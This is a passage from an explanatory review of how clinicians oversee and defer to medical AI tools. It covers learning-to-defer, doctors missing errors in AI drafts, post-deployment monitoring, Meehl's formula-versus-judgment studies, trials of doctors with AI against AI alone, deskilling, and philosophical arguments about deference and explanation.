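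This happened even though every clinician in the group had ticked a box confirming that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Compared with having no AI, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by two points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was not designed to compare such groups.

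The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the later mistakes. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because unneeded treatments returned almost to their original level. The test made abstention look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so some wrong ones will still reach the doctor.

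For these patients, missing a needed treatment is often worse than giving an unneeded one, because a delay in antibiotics can be fatal. A hospital might therefore prefer a message prompting the doctor to assess the patient for pneumonia herself, though the study didn't test one.

### Choosing between the tool and the doctor

An abstaining tool usually considers only its own chance of being wrong. A learning-to-defer system also estimates the doctor's. In its simplest form, it follows this rule:

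send the case to the doctor if P(doctor is right | case) > P(tool is right | case)

Here P(doctor is right | case) is the probability that the doctor would be right about a case with these features. Developers estimate it from past cases for which they know the doctor's answer, the tool's answer and the truth. They can also include the cost of the doctor's time, or count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

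An abstaining tool and a learning-to-defer system can make opposite decisions about the same scan. Suppose the abstaining tool withholds any answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. On a scan with a very faint shadow, the tool has a 70% chance of being right and the doctor has a 60% chance. The tool would abstain, but a learning-to-defer system would use its answer. On a scan that shows an unusual implant, the tool has a 90% chance of being right and the doctor has a 97% chance. The abstaining tool would answer, but a learning-to-defer system would send the scan to the doctor.

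The rule is only as good as the two estimates. A system that learned from experienced radiologists would send too many cases to a trainee. The rule also relies on the recorded data, so it routes a patient with a miscounted breathing rate as it would an ordinary patient.

Jabbour and colleagues cite one test with people, a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task, which found that deferring to people could reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. The system in that experiment showed either its whole answer or nothing, whereas a medical tool may report on several illnesses at once and defer on only one. For the treatment decisions in Jabbour and colleagues' study, the usual simulation would have predicted 62% accuracy after the tool deferred, but the clinicians achieved 55%. Developers therefore need to test medical systems with clinicians before relying on a simulated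 benefit.

### Doctors who check AI drafts

Hospitals often rely on doctors to correct AI-written documents before signing them. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of this safeguard at a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to either a discharge summary that staff assembled from a template or one that an open-weight language model drafted and a doctor checked. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

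The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

An unsupported statement gives the doctor a reason to look twice because it adds something she doesn't remember, whereas a wrong expansion of an abbreviation replaces something that was already there. For example, a doctor might write "RTA" for a road traffic accident, and the model might expand it to renal tubular acidosis, a kidney disorder. That error would stand out in the notes of a child with a broken arm, but many wrong expansions look plausible in context, and a busy doctor may read the meaning she intended instead of what the model wrote.

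Yesil's title makes the results sound more dangerous than they were. The researchers rated none of the errors in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-assisted summaries about as well as the others. But the trial included only 58 AI drafts. If 2% of such drafts led to a serious error, a trial this size would have about a 30% chance of finding none.

Omissions may be harder to catch than either kind of error, because the doctor has to remember what should be there. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reported that 47% of summaries by GPT-4, a 2023 model, left out relevant information and 42% contained invented information. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. The omissions were mainly in the patient's history and physical examination, which another doctor might need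 in order to question the diagnosis.

Editing can also remove useful material. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, reported by JUCM, judges rated notes for completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors' own notes scored 4.03, unedited AI drafts 4.34 and AI drafts that doctors had edited 4.23. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 with the AI drafts, which leaves little time to compare a note with the patient's record.

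A doctor's approval is weak evidence that a document is accurate. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors judged summaries without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. They approved 92% of those drafted by GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. This is good evidence that the AI summaries were useful and that clinicians' summaries are an imperfect standard, but it doesn't show how many errors the doctors missed. Measuring that requires checking the approved summaries against the full records.

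### Oversight after a tool goes into use

These checks also have to continue after a hospital introduces a tool. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal system for clinicians to oversee the tool afterwards.

Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, which is more than the review can show. Some hospitals may have had oversight that the researchers didn't describe, especially if they were writing about the tool's accuracy. Twelve studies are also a small sample. Still, hospitals have little guidance on how to monitor these tools. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 publications, found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on what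 to measure and how. A third of the publications were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations.

Someone also needs the time and authority to act on the monitoring results. At the Brigham, daily counts could have revealed the missing amiodarone reminders years earlier if somebody had been responsible for checking the counts. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, argues that having a human in charge is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, have too little time or receive too many recommendations. It suggests that hospitals monitor missing data, a tool's accuracy in different groups of patients and how often clinicians override the tool.

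A hospital can easily count how often clinicians override a tool, but the rate is hard to interpret. A fall could mean that the tool has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. A rise could mean that they are catching more errors or rejecting more good advice. To find out which, the hospital has to follow up the patients and determine whether the clinician or the tool was right.

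## Trials and comparisons: what is lost when clinicians ignore good advice

In studies that compare their accuracy, formulas and AI models often match or beat clinicians who have the same information. In several recent experiments, doctors who could consult an AI model did worse than the model alone, so they must have missed or rejected some of its good answers. Trials with real patients show that tools can help find disease, but it is less clear that they make patients healthier.

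### Formulas against clinical judgment

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways to make a forecast about a person. An expert can think the facts over, or a clerk can put them into a formula. About 20 studies had compared the two methods by then. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one.

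In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, psychiatrists met before treatment to predict how each patient would do, while a scale added up 30 items from the patient's history and examination. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the full remissions and the psychiatrists 52%. Among patients who didn't improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale probably did better because of how it combined the items.

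William Grove later led a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, published in full in 2000. It covered medical diagnosis and prognosis as well as predictions about students, employees and prisoners. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians in eight, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. A clear difference was one at least as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula used, and their experience made little difference to the result.

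Grove and Meehl's explanation is that people weight facts wrongly and inconsistently. A formula gives the same answer for the same facts, even at the end of a night shift.

The case for formulas is weaker in everyday diagnosis. The rules doctors use to exclude particular illnesses are rarely better than the doctors' own judgment. Often the main difference is that one misses fewer diagnoses and the other raises fewer false alarms.

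### The broken-leg case

Meehl also described a case where anyone should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula does not account for broken legs, so it would be absurd to stick with the 84%.

Clinicians often defend their overrides with this example, arguing that every patient has something the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl reply that if a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about the same patients, they score equally on those where they agree. A clinician who was usually right when they disagreed would therefore do better overall. In the studies, clinicians seldom do, so their overrides can't usually be right.

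Some overrides may still be good ones. In this invented example, a clinician disagrees with a formula about 200 patients:

| Reason for the disagreement | Patients | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| She weighs the same facts differently | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 110 |

The clinician gets 20 fewer patients right than the formula if she overrides it every time, but 16 more if she overrides it only when she knows a decisive fact. Forbidding all overrides would lose those 16. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding, although in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could keep to one.

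The broken leg is decisive because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. Some input faults are just as clear. Weighing the toddler in the emergency department again settles whether the child weighed 25 pounds or 25 kilograms, and the right dose can then be calculated by multiplication. When a doctor thinks the man with the chest infection looks worse than his score, it is less certain both that she is correct and what her impression implies. She may be right, but her impression is more like the 180 disagreements than the 20.

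### Doctors with an AI model, and the model alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

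The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gained almost nothing from having access to GPT-4, even though it scored 92% on its own.

Ignoring good advice is only part of the explanation. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors had to work out what to ask. The 92% is not a share of correct diagnoses, and it comes from only three runs through six cases. The trial took place in late 2023, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4.

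Doctors did better in a companion trial from the same period, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. The 92 doctors in it answered open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, and those given GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

More recent trials have changed how the doctor and the model work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same type of case and scoring as Goh's team. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyse the case separately from the doctor, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own and 43 saw it afterwards. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

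The new workflow probably explains much of the improvement, because GPT-4 alone and doctors without AI both scored about the same as in the earlier trial. But the doctors were also more familiar with AI. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's doctors. The 75% also appears to come from the answers the second group gave before seeing the model's analysis, so some of that group's improvement could come from taking another look at the case.

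Everett and colleagues also found a weakness in using AI for a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, they compared the three diagnoses the doctor listed with the three the model listed. All three matched in 3% of cases when the model went first and in 48% when the doctor went first, even though the model was supposed to reason independently. A doctor who types in a mistaken diagnosis may get it back as apparent confirmation.

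Specialists have shown the same gap with newer models. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians put the right kidney disease among their top three diagnoses 57.5% of the time with GPT-5's suggestions and 37.2% without. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestions. The comparison group had no other reference sources, which probably made the benefit look larger.

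Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 doctors in China to plan treatment for patients with complicated lung cancer. The score, out of 100, measured how many of an expert panel's requirements each plan met. Doctors gained nearly 13 points with the team's own AI tool, MedGPT Clinical Explorer. With only reference material from the same knowledge base, they gained more than half as much. The tool's own plans scored another 19 points higher and were shorter than the doctors', so extra length can't explain the gap.

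| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial, 2026 | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | MedGPT Clinical Explorer | 53 | 66 | About 85 |

The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. In every row, doctors using AI scored lower than the AI alone, though in Everett's trial the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

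### Cases that doctors still judge better

Some doctors conclude from results like these that having doctors supervise AI can make care worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who think AI alone will probably soon beat doctors using AI at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in and outside medicine, which found that combining people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in care without doctors.

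They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on one of the most detailed studies of which cases to leave to doctors. His team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI model ranked patients more accurately than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its answers too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls "automation neglect".

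Within that average, radiologists gained most when they were unsure and the model's confidence was high, but its advice made them worse when its confidence was low. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the X-rays on which its confidence is high and clinicians should read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure. This would work well if the model's confidence were reliable, but a model can also have high confidence on an unusable input, as the heart-tracing models did when the electrodes were misplaced.

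Doctors also have an advantage when somebody still has to collect the facts. Goh and colleagues warn that their results don't support using GPT-4 without a doctor, because clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written them up. The model never had to notice that a patient was confused or had left something out.

AI can still help when the doctor does the questioning. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Because the patients were simulated, the study could not measure whether the extra correct diagnoses improved health.

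### Breast screening in Sweden

Few studies of clinicians working with AI measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. About 86% reported positive results, but most measured short-term performance on a task. Of the 26 studies about treatment decisions, only four measured patient outcomes.

The largest trial of AI in breast screening provides much stronger evidence. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist normally read only those with high scores. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

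According to *Augmentation or erosion*, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%. Both had a specificity of 98.5%, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The table scales the trial's rates up to 100,000 women in each group:

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 640 | 500 |
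| Cancers found between screenings | 155 | 176 |
| Total | 795 | 676 |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include those the radiologists missed. There were 21 fewer of these between-screening cancers with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI would make them much more common, and the results showed that it didn't.

The total is harder to interpret. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 119 more cancers in the AI group. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The sensitivity of 80.5% counts both kinds as successes, and the trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

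Even so, a hospital that rejected this system would probably find fewer cancers and need more of its radiologists' time. The trial compared two ways of organising the work, so an individual radiologist cannot use it to decide what to do when she disagrees with the software about a mammogram.

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes it as a safety net that runs in the background at key points in a visit, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment. The version in the later trial used GPT-4o to check the notes, according to Michigan Public (2026). The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who are not doctors but see patients on their own. One of them, Njeri, told reporters that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart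 defect, which a specialist confirmed, in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Shroff, 2025, *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*). The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better with it. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to use the record system with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

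Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. At a failure rate of 2%, that range runs from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to about two more. The researchers concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

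The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most urgent alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate, according to epocrates. Dozens of the alerts may still have been unsafe or inappropriate, but clinicians were free to reject them. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool also rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had it. ReachMD reports that spending on antibiotics was also lower.

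Better decisions may have made little difference to the main result because most patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does. A missed heart defect may not cause trouble for months. The trial also tested the effect of offering advice, so every good alert that a clinical officer ignored would have reduced the measured benefit. The trial can't show how patients would have done if the officers had always followed the tool.

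### Loss of unaided skill

Doctors who use a good tool every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspicious areas on the screen can help doctors find more adenomas. In a randomised trial of 685 patients described in *Augmentation or erosion*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Much of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

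A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI software before and after their hospitals began using it routinely. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. If routine use of the software caused the drop, doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

The study can't establish the cause, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Patients in the later period may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also doesn't show whether the loss would last. *Augmentation or erosion* therefore rates the finding as only a signal. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then test them all without it.

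Even a real loss of skill wouldn't necessarily be a reason to avoid the tool. If the software raises a doctor's adenoma detection rate by 14 percentage points when it is on, and her rate falls by six points when it is off, she still finds adenomas in more patients overall if she has it for more than about 30% of them. With the smaller gain from the second trial, the threshold is about 40%. This rough calculation combines different studies and assumes that her loss of skill doesn't also reduce what she finds with the software on.

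Clinicians' loss of skill would matter most when the tool fails. After the fault in its drug records, the US Department of Veterans Affairs asked clinicians to check for dangerous drug combinations by hand. A clinician who has relied on software for these checks for ten years may no longer do them well.

### Average benefit and a patient with wrong data

A trial's average includes a few patients with incorrect data among those whose data were correct. Suppose a tool is tested on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a serious error in their records. The tool is right for 92% of the patients with correct data but only 30% of those with errors. A doctor who examines the patients herself is right for 80% of each group.

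| | Patients | Tool right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound data | 980 | 902 | 784 |
| Wrong data | 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 908 | 800 |

The trial would correctly show that the tool is better on average. But for the 20 patients with wrong data, following the tool would lead to ten more mistakes than following the doctor, provided she doesn't rely on the same wrong data. The researchers would probably not report this, since 20 patients are too few to analyse and they may not know which patients had wrong data.

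Trials can also have fewer data errors than ordinary practice, because researchers train the staff and watch for technical faults. In this example, the tool would become worse than the doctor on average if errors affected more than about 19% of patients. A broken data feed, like the one at the Brigham, could push errors above that level overnight. The Kenyan trial used notes that clinicians typed during ordinary visits, so its average should include the effect of everyday mistakes, but it gives no separate result for patients whose notes were wrong.

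Grove and Meehl discuss a related problem: one person belongs to many groups with different risks. They use Meehl himself as the example. As a 75-year-old white man, he had a certain chance of dying within a year, which his damaged heart valve raised and his daily five-mile walk lowered. Each figure was correct for its group, and an insurer would want the narrowest group with enough people to give a stable figure.

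No trial of the prescribing software reports a success rate for children whose weight is known to be in the wrong unit. Once a doctor corrects a child's weight and reruns the calculation, the trial results apply to that child as they do to any other patient.

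## Arguments about when a clinician should defer

A clinician has to choose between her own judgment and a tool's only when the two differ. So she needs to know how often the tool is right when it disagrees with her, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. Philosophers and doctors have proposed several rules for these disagreements. Most still work when the data is wrong if the clinician can see a sign of the error, but none helps if she can't.

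### Who is probably right

Suppose a tool and a doctor each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The tool is right for 90% of them and the doctor for 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 720 | 180 |
| Tool wrong | 80 | 20 |

They disagree about 260 patients, and the tool is right about 180 of those, or 69%. If the tool's accuracy is a and the doctor's is c, the general formula is:

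P(tool is right | they disagree) = a(1 − c) ÷ [a(1 − c) + c(1 − a)]

On these figures the doctor should usually defer, but if she always does, she will be wrong in almost a third of the disagreements.

The formula uses the tool's accuracy for patients like the one the clinician is treating. Suppose she notices a sign of bad data, such as a recorded weight that can't be the child's, and the tool is right for only 60% of patients with such a sign. If her own accuracy is still 80%, the tool is right in only 27% of these disagreements and she should override it. She can do so without proving that the data are wrong, as long as she has good reason to think that the tool's accuracy for this patient has fallen below hers.

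The 69% is also an average over two kinds of disagreement, and the two percentages can be very different if the illness is rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the tool and the doctor are each as accurate for ill patients as for well ones.

| Tool's answer | Doctor's answer | Patients | Truly ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Well | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Well | Ill | 170 | 8 (5%) |

When the tool and the doctor disagree, the tool is nearly always right if it rates the patient as healthy, but wrong four times out of five if it flags the patient.

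### When mistakes have unequal costs

A doctor can still have good reason to act on an alert that is probably wrong, because missing an illness may do much more harm than treating someone who doesn't have it. She should treat if:

P(ill) > harm of overtreating ÷ (harm of overtreating + harm of missing)

If a missed illness is three times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 25% and she should treat neither group in the table. If it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10% and she should treat the 90 patients whom only the tool flags as ill. If it is 30 times as harmful, the threshold is about 3% and she should treat both groups, including the 170 patients for whom the tool's finding of no illness is almost certainly right. The accuracy of the tool and the doctor is the same in all three cases, and only the relative harm of a missed illness changes.

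Deferring to a tool may also affect the doctor and the patient differently. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient could come to harm if the tool was right. Ordering a biopsy may therefore be easier for her even when it isn't better for the patient.

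### When the tool and the doctor make the same mistake

Agreement between the tool and the doctor is reassuring only if either could have been wrong without the other. In the first table, both are wrong for 20 patients, so fewer than 3% of their 740 shared answers are mistaken. Suppose instead that the laboratory reports a wrong result for 60 of the 1,000 patients, and that this leads both the tool and the doctor to the wrong answer for all 60. If their overall accuracy is still 90% and 80%, they are both wrong for 66 patients, and almost 8% of their shared answers are mistaken.

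Shared errors also make disagreements rarer. In this version the tool and the doctor disagree about only 168 patients, and the tool is right about 134 of them, or 80%. However much their mistakes overlap, the tool is right in 100 more disagreements than the doctor, because it is right about 100 more patients overall. So using the same data as the tool doesn't justify frequent overrides, though it does give the doctor reason to be less confident when the two agree.

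Shared errors occur in practice too. In Copenhagen, researchers tested a model that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Hildt (2025) reports in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that the model and the dispatchers missed the same patients in the trial, although the model missed fewer. Both had only the call to go on, so a caller's misleading description could have fooled both.

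A second tool may not provide an independent check. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) points out that errors vary from one clinician to another, whereas a model's errors can affect the same group of patients in every hospital that uses it.

### Following the more accurate source

The simplest rule is to follow whichever source has the better record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines a strong version called AI preemptionism, in which the tool's answer replaces the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. The argument for it is that any compromise with a less reliable source lowers accuracy. In the first example, a doctor who always defers is right about 900 patients. If she sides with herself in a quarter of the disagreements, based on a feeling unrelated to who is right, she is right about only 875.

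Lange rejects this view, mainly because a tool may lack a fact that the doctor has. Its good record can also lead her to assume that it has taken that fact into account. He adds that AI systems show no hesitation that might warn her of an error, and that a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained answer is left with none. A preemptionist could reply that patients need the right treatment more than they need their doctor to have reasons. That is a fair reply to the last objection but not to the first, because a tool that lacks an important fact is less likely to recommend the right treatment.

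Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated. Recent trials of AI models working alone weaken this objection for written cases, but not for cases where someone still has to examine the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens as a defence of deference, but it is better read as an explanation of why deference is tempting than as a recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues quote its remark that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", but the original sentence continues "especially for a novice". Grote and Berens introduce the idea as something that "might be argued", and say they don't intend to settle the debate. They conclude that deferring "lacks proper epistemic support", because doctors can't assess how reliable an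 opaque and often overconfident algorithm is in a given case. They also warn that doctors may defer to protect themselves from blame.

In another paper that Pozzi and colleagues cite, Jens Bjerring and Jacob Busch do argue that a doctor who wants to be right should align her verdict with a superior AI system's. But they add that this would violate "central tenets of patient-centered medicine". So neither paper supports simply doing what the tool recommends.

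### Treating the answer as one reason among others

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence account, in which the tool's answer carries a lot of weight but the doctor keeps her own reasons and considers them together. She defers by default to a tool with a proven advantage, and she suspends or reconsiders this in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the tool was validated.
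- There is evidence that the tool is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it.
- The doctor has independent evidence that the tool plausibly did not consider.

Bad data can fall under the second or the fourth condition. If a doctor knows that a data feed has been unreliable all week, she has evidence of recurring errors. If a patient tells the doctor about an allergy that isn't in the record, the doctor has evidence the tool lacked. The broken-leg case is an extreme example of such evidence.

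Lange doesn't explain how to weigh the new evidence, but we can do it with probability theory. In the first example, when the doctor and the tool disagree, the odds that the tool is right are 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1. Suppose the doctor then learns a fact the tool didn't have, and this fact is four times as likely to be true if she is right as it is if the tool is right. The odds become 2.25 to 4, and the chance that the tool is right falls from 69% to 36%. If the fact is only twice as likely to be true if she is right, the tool still has a 53% chance of being right.

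The calculation also shows the account's main weakness. A doctor can nearly always think of a fact the tool may not have used, such as how tired the patient looks. If she overestimates how much that fact matters, or counts it again after using it to reach her first judgment, she will override the tool too often. Lange's conditions specify when she should reconsider, but they don't prevent either mistake.

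Some doctors already seem to combine a tool's advice with their own judgment. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients along with advice from a validated cancer-risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave equal weight to the calculator and to their own judgment. Equal weighting is sensible if the two are equally accurate, but it gives the doctor's judgment too much weight if the calculator is much more accurate.

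*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) suggests combining the doctor's probabilities with the tool's by adding them and rescaling the total to 100%. If a doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and the tool's figures are 10% and 90%, the combined figures are 45% and 55%. The result is only as good as the probabilities used. A tool that reports 90% but is right only 70% of the time will pull the combined figures too far towards its own answer.

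Lange thinks his account would help doctors keep their skills, because they would have to remain alert to reasons not to defer. This benefit is uncertain, because a doctor who has already lost some skill may not recognise such reasons.

### Trusting a tool that nobody can explain

The most accurate tools are often opaque, meaning nobody can follow how they get from the data to the answer. Some philosophers think doctors can still rely on these tools if the tools have been properly tested.

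Alex London is one of the best-known defenders of this view. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes his argument that opaque AI is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". He argues that doctors often only partly understand why a treatment works, so careful testing of its practical benefits matters more than an explanation. Doctors routinely used some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked.

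Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that explanations can't solve the problem of opacity. Developers usually explain an opaque model with a second program that produces something like a heat map. The doctor then has to trust that this second program, which may be just as opaque, describes the first one correctly. Durán and Jongsma propose basing trust on signs of reliability instead: tests against known answers and real-world results, checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model, the tool's history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

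This argument is strong, but it doesn't apply to simple scores such as NEWS, whose points a doctor can check without a second program.

The larger difficulty is that a doctor can learn little about today's data from an algorithm's good record. *From understanding to justifying*, a 2024 paper on the same theory, accepts that a reliable algorithm will make occasional errors. That is reasonable in general, but a doctor needs to know whether this patient's result is one of them. QRISK2's formula was sound when English practices used it with the wrong codes, so validating the formula would not have revealed the fault. Reliability can also differ between hospitals, as Durán and Jongsma note about Watson for Oncology in New York and Copenhagen.

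*When the Algorithm Speaks First* goes further and denies that accuracy across a test population supports any conclusion about an individual. That is too strong, because a doctor who disagrees with a tool and has nothing else to go on will be right more often if she uses the tool's record than if she ignores it. She relies on drug trials in the same way, though she has never met the participants. *Beyond Automation* (2026) puts the question better by asking whether a probability can reasonably count as knowledge "for this decision, in this patient, under these conditions".

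### Requiring an explanation

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares two views of when a doctor may use an opaque tool's output. On the Validation View, she may use it if the tool has passed the same kind of tests as drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she also needs an explanation of why the tool produced that output. Holm defends the second view, but only for decisions that doctor and patient make together.

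Holm's main example, taken from Bjerring and Busch, is a woman with breast cancer. An opaque tool ranks her options and puts removing both breasts first. It lists the side effects but doesn't explain why this operation should work better than the alternatives. Her doctor can only tell her that the tool is usually right, and Holm thinks this isn't enough for her to make an informed choice about such a serious operation.

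Critics of the Explanation View say that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output but not which feature there mattered, so doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for themselves. They also say that explanations produced afterwards often don't give the real reasons for the output. Holm replies that developers could add text to the heat map, and that a simplified explanation can still be useful. Scientists learn from the ideal gas law, for instance, although no real gas obeys it exactly. He accepts that current methods still have to reach that standard. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did not clearly reduce the harm from biased models.

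Durán and Jongsma have a good reply to the breast cancer example, which is that doctors need to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works. The woman's doctor could use ordinary medical evidence to tell her how often cancer returns after each operation. If that evidence supports the tool's ranking, it gives her the explanation she needs. If it doesn't, the doctor has a reason to doubt the ranking, and an explanation of how the tool produced it would be more useful than if the evidence had agreed.

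An explanation might also persuade people to take good advice. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who received the model's alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Hildt suggests that the lack of an explanation may be one reason, but nobody has studied why the alerts made so little difference. Frequent false alarms and poor training are equally plausible reasons.

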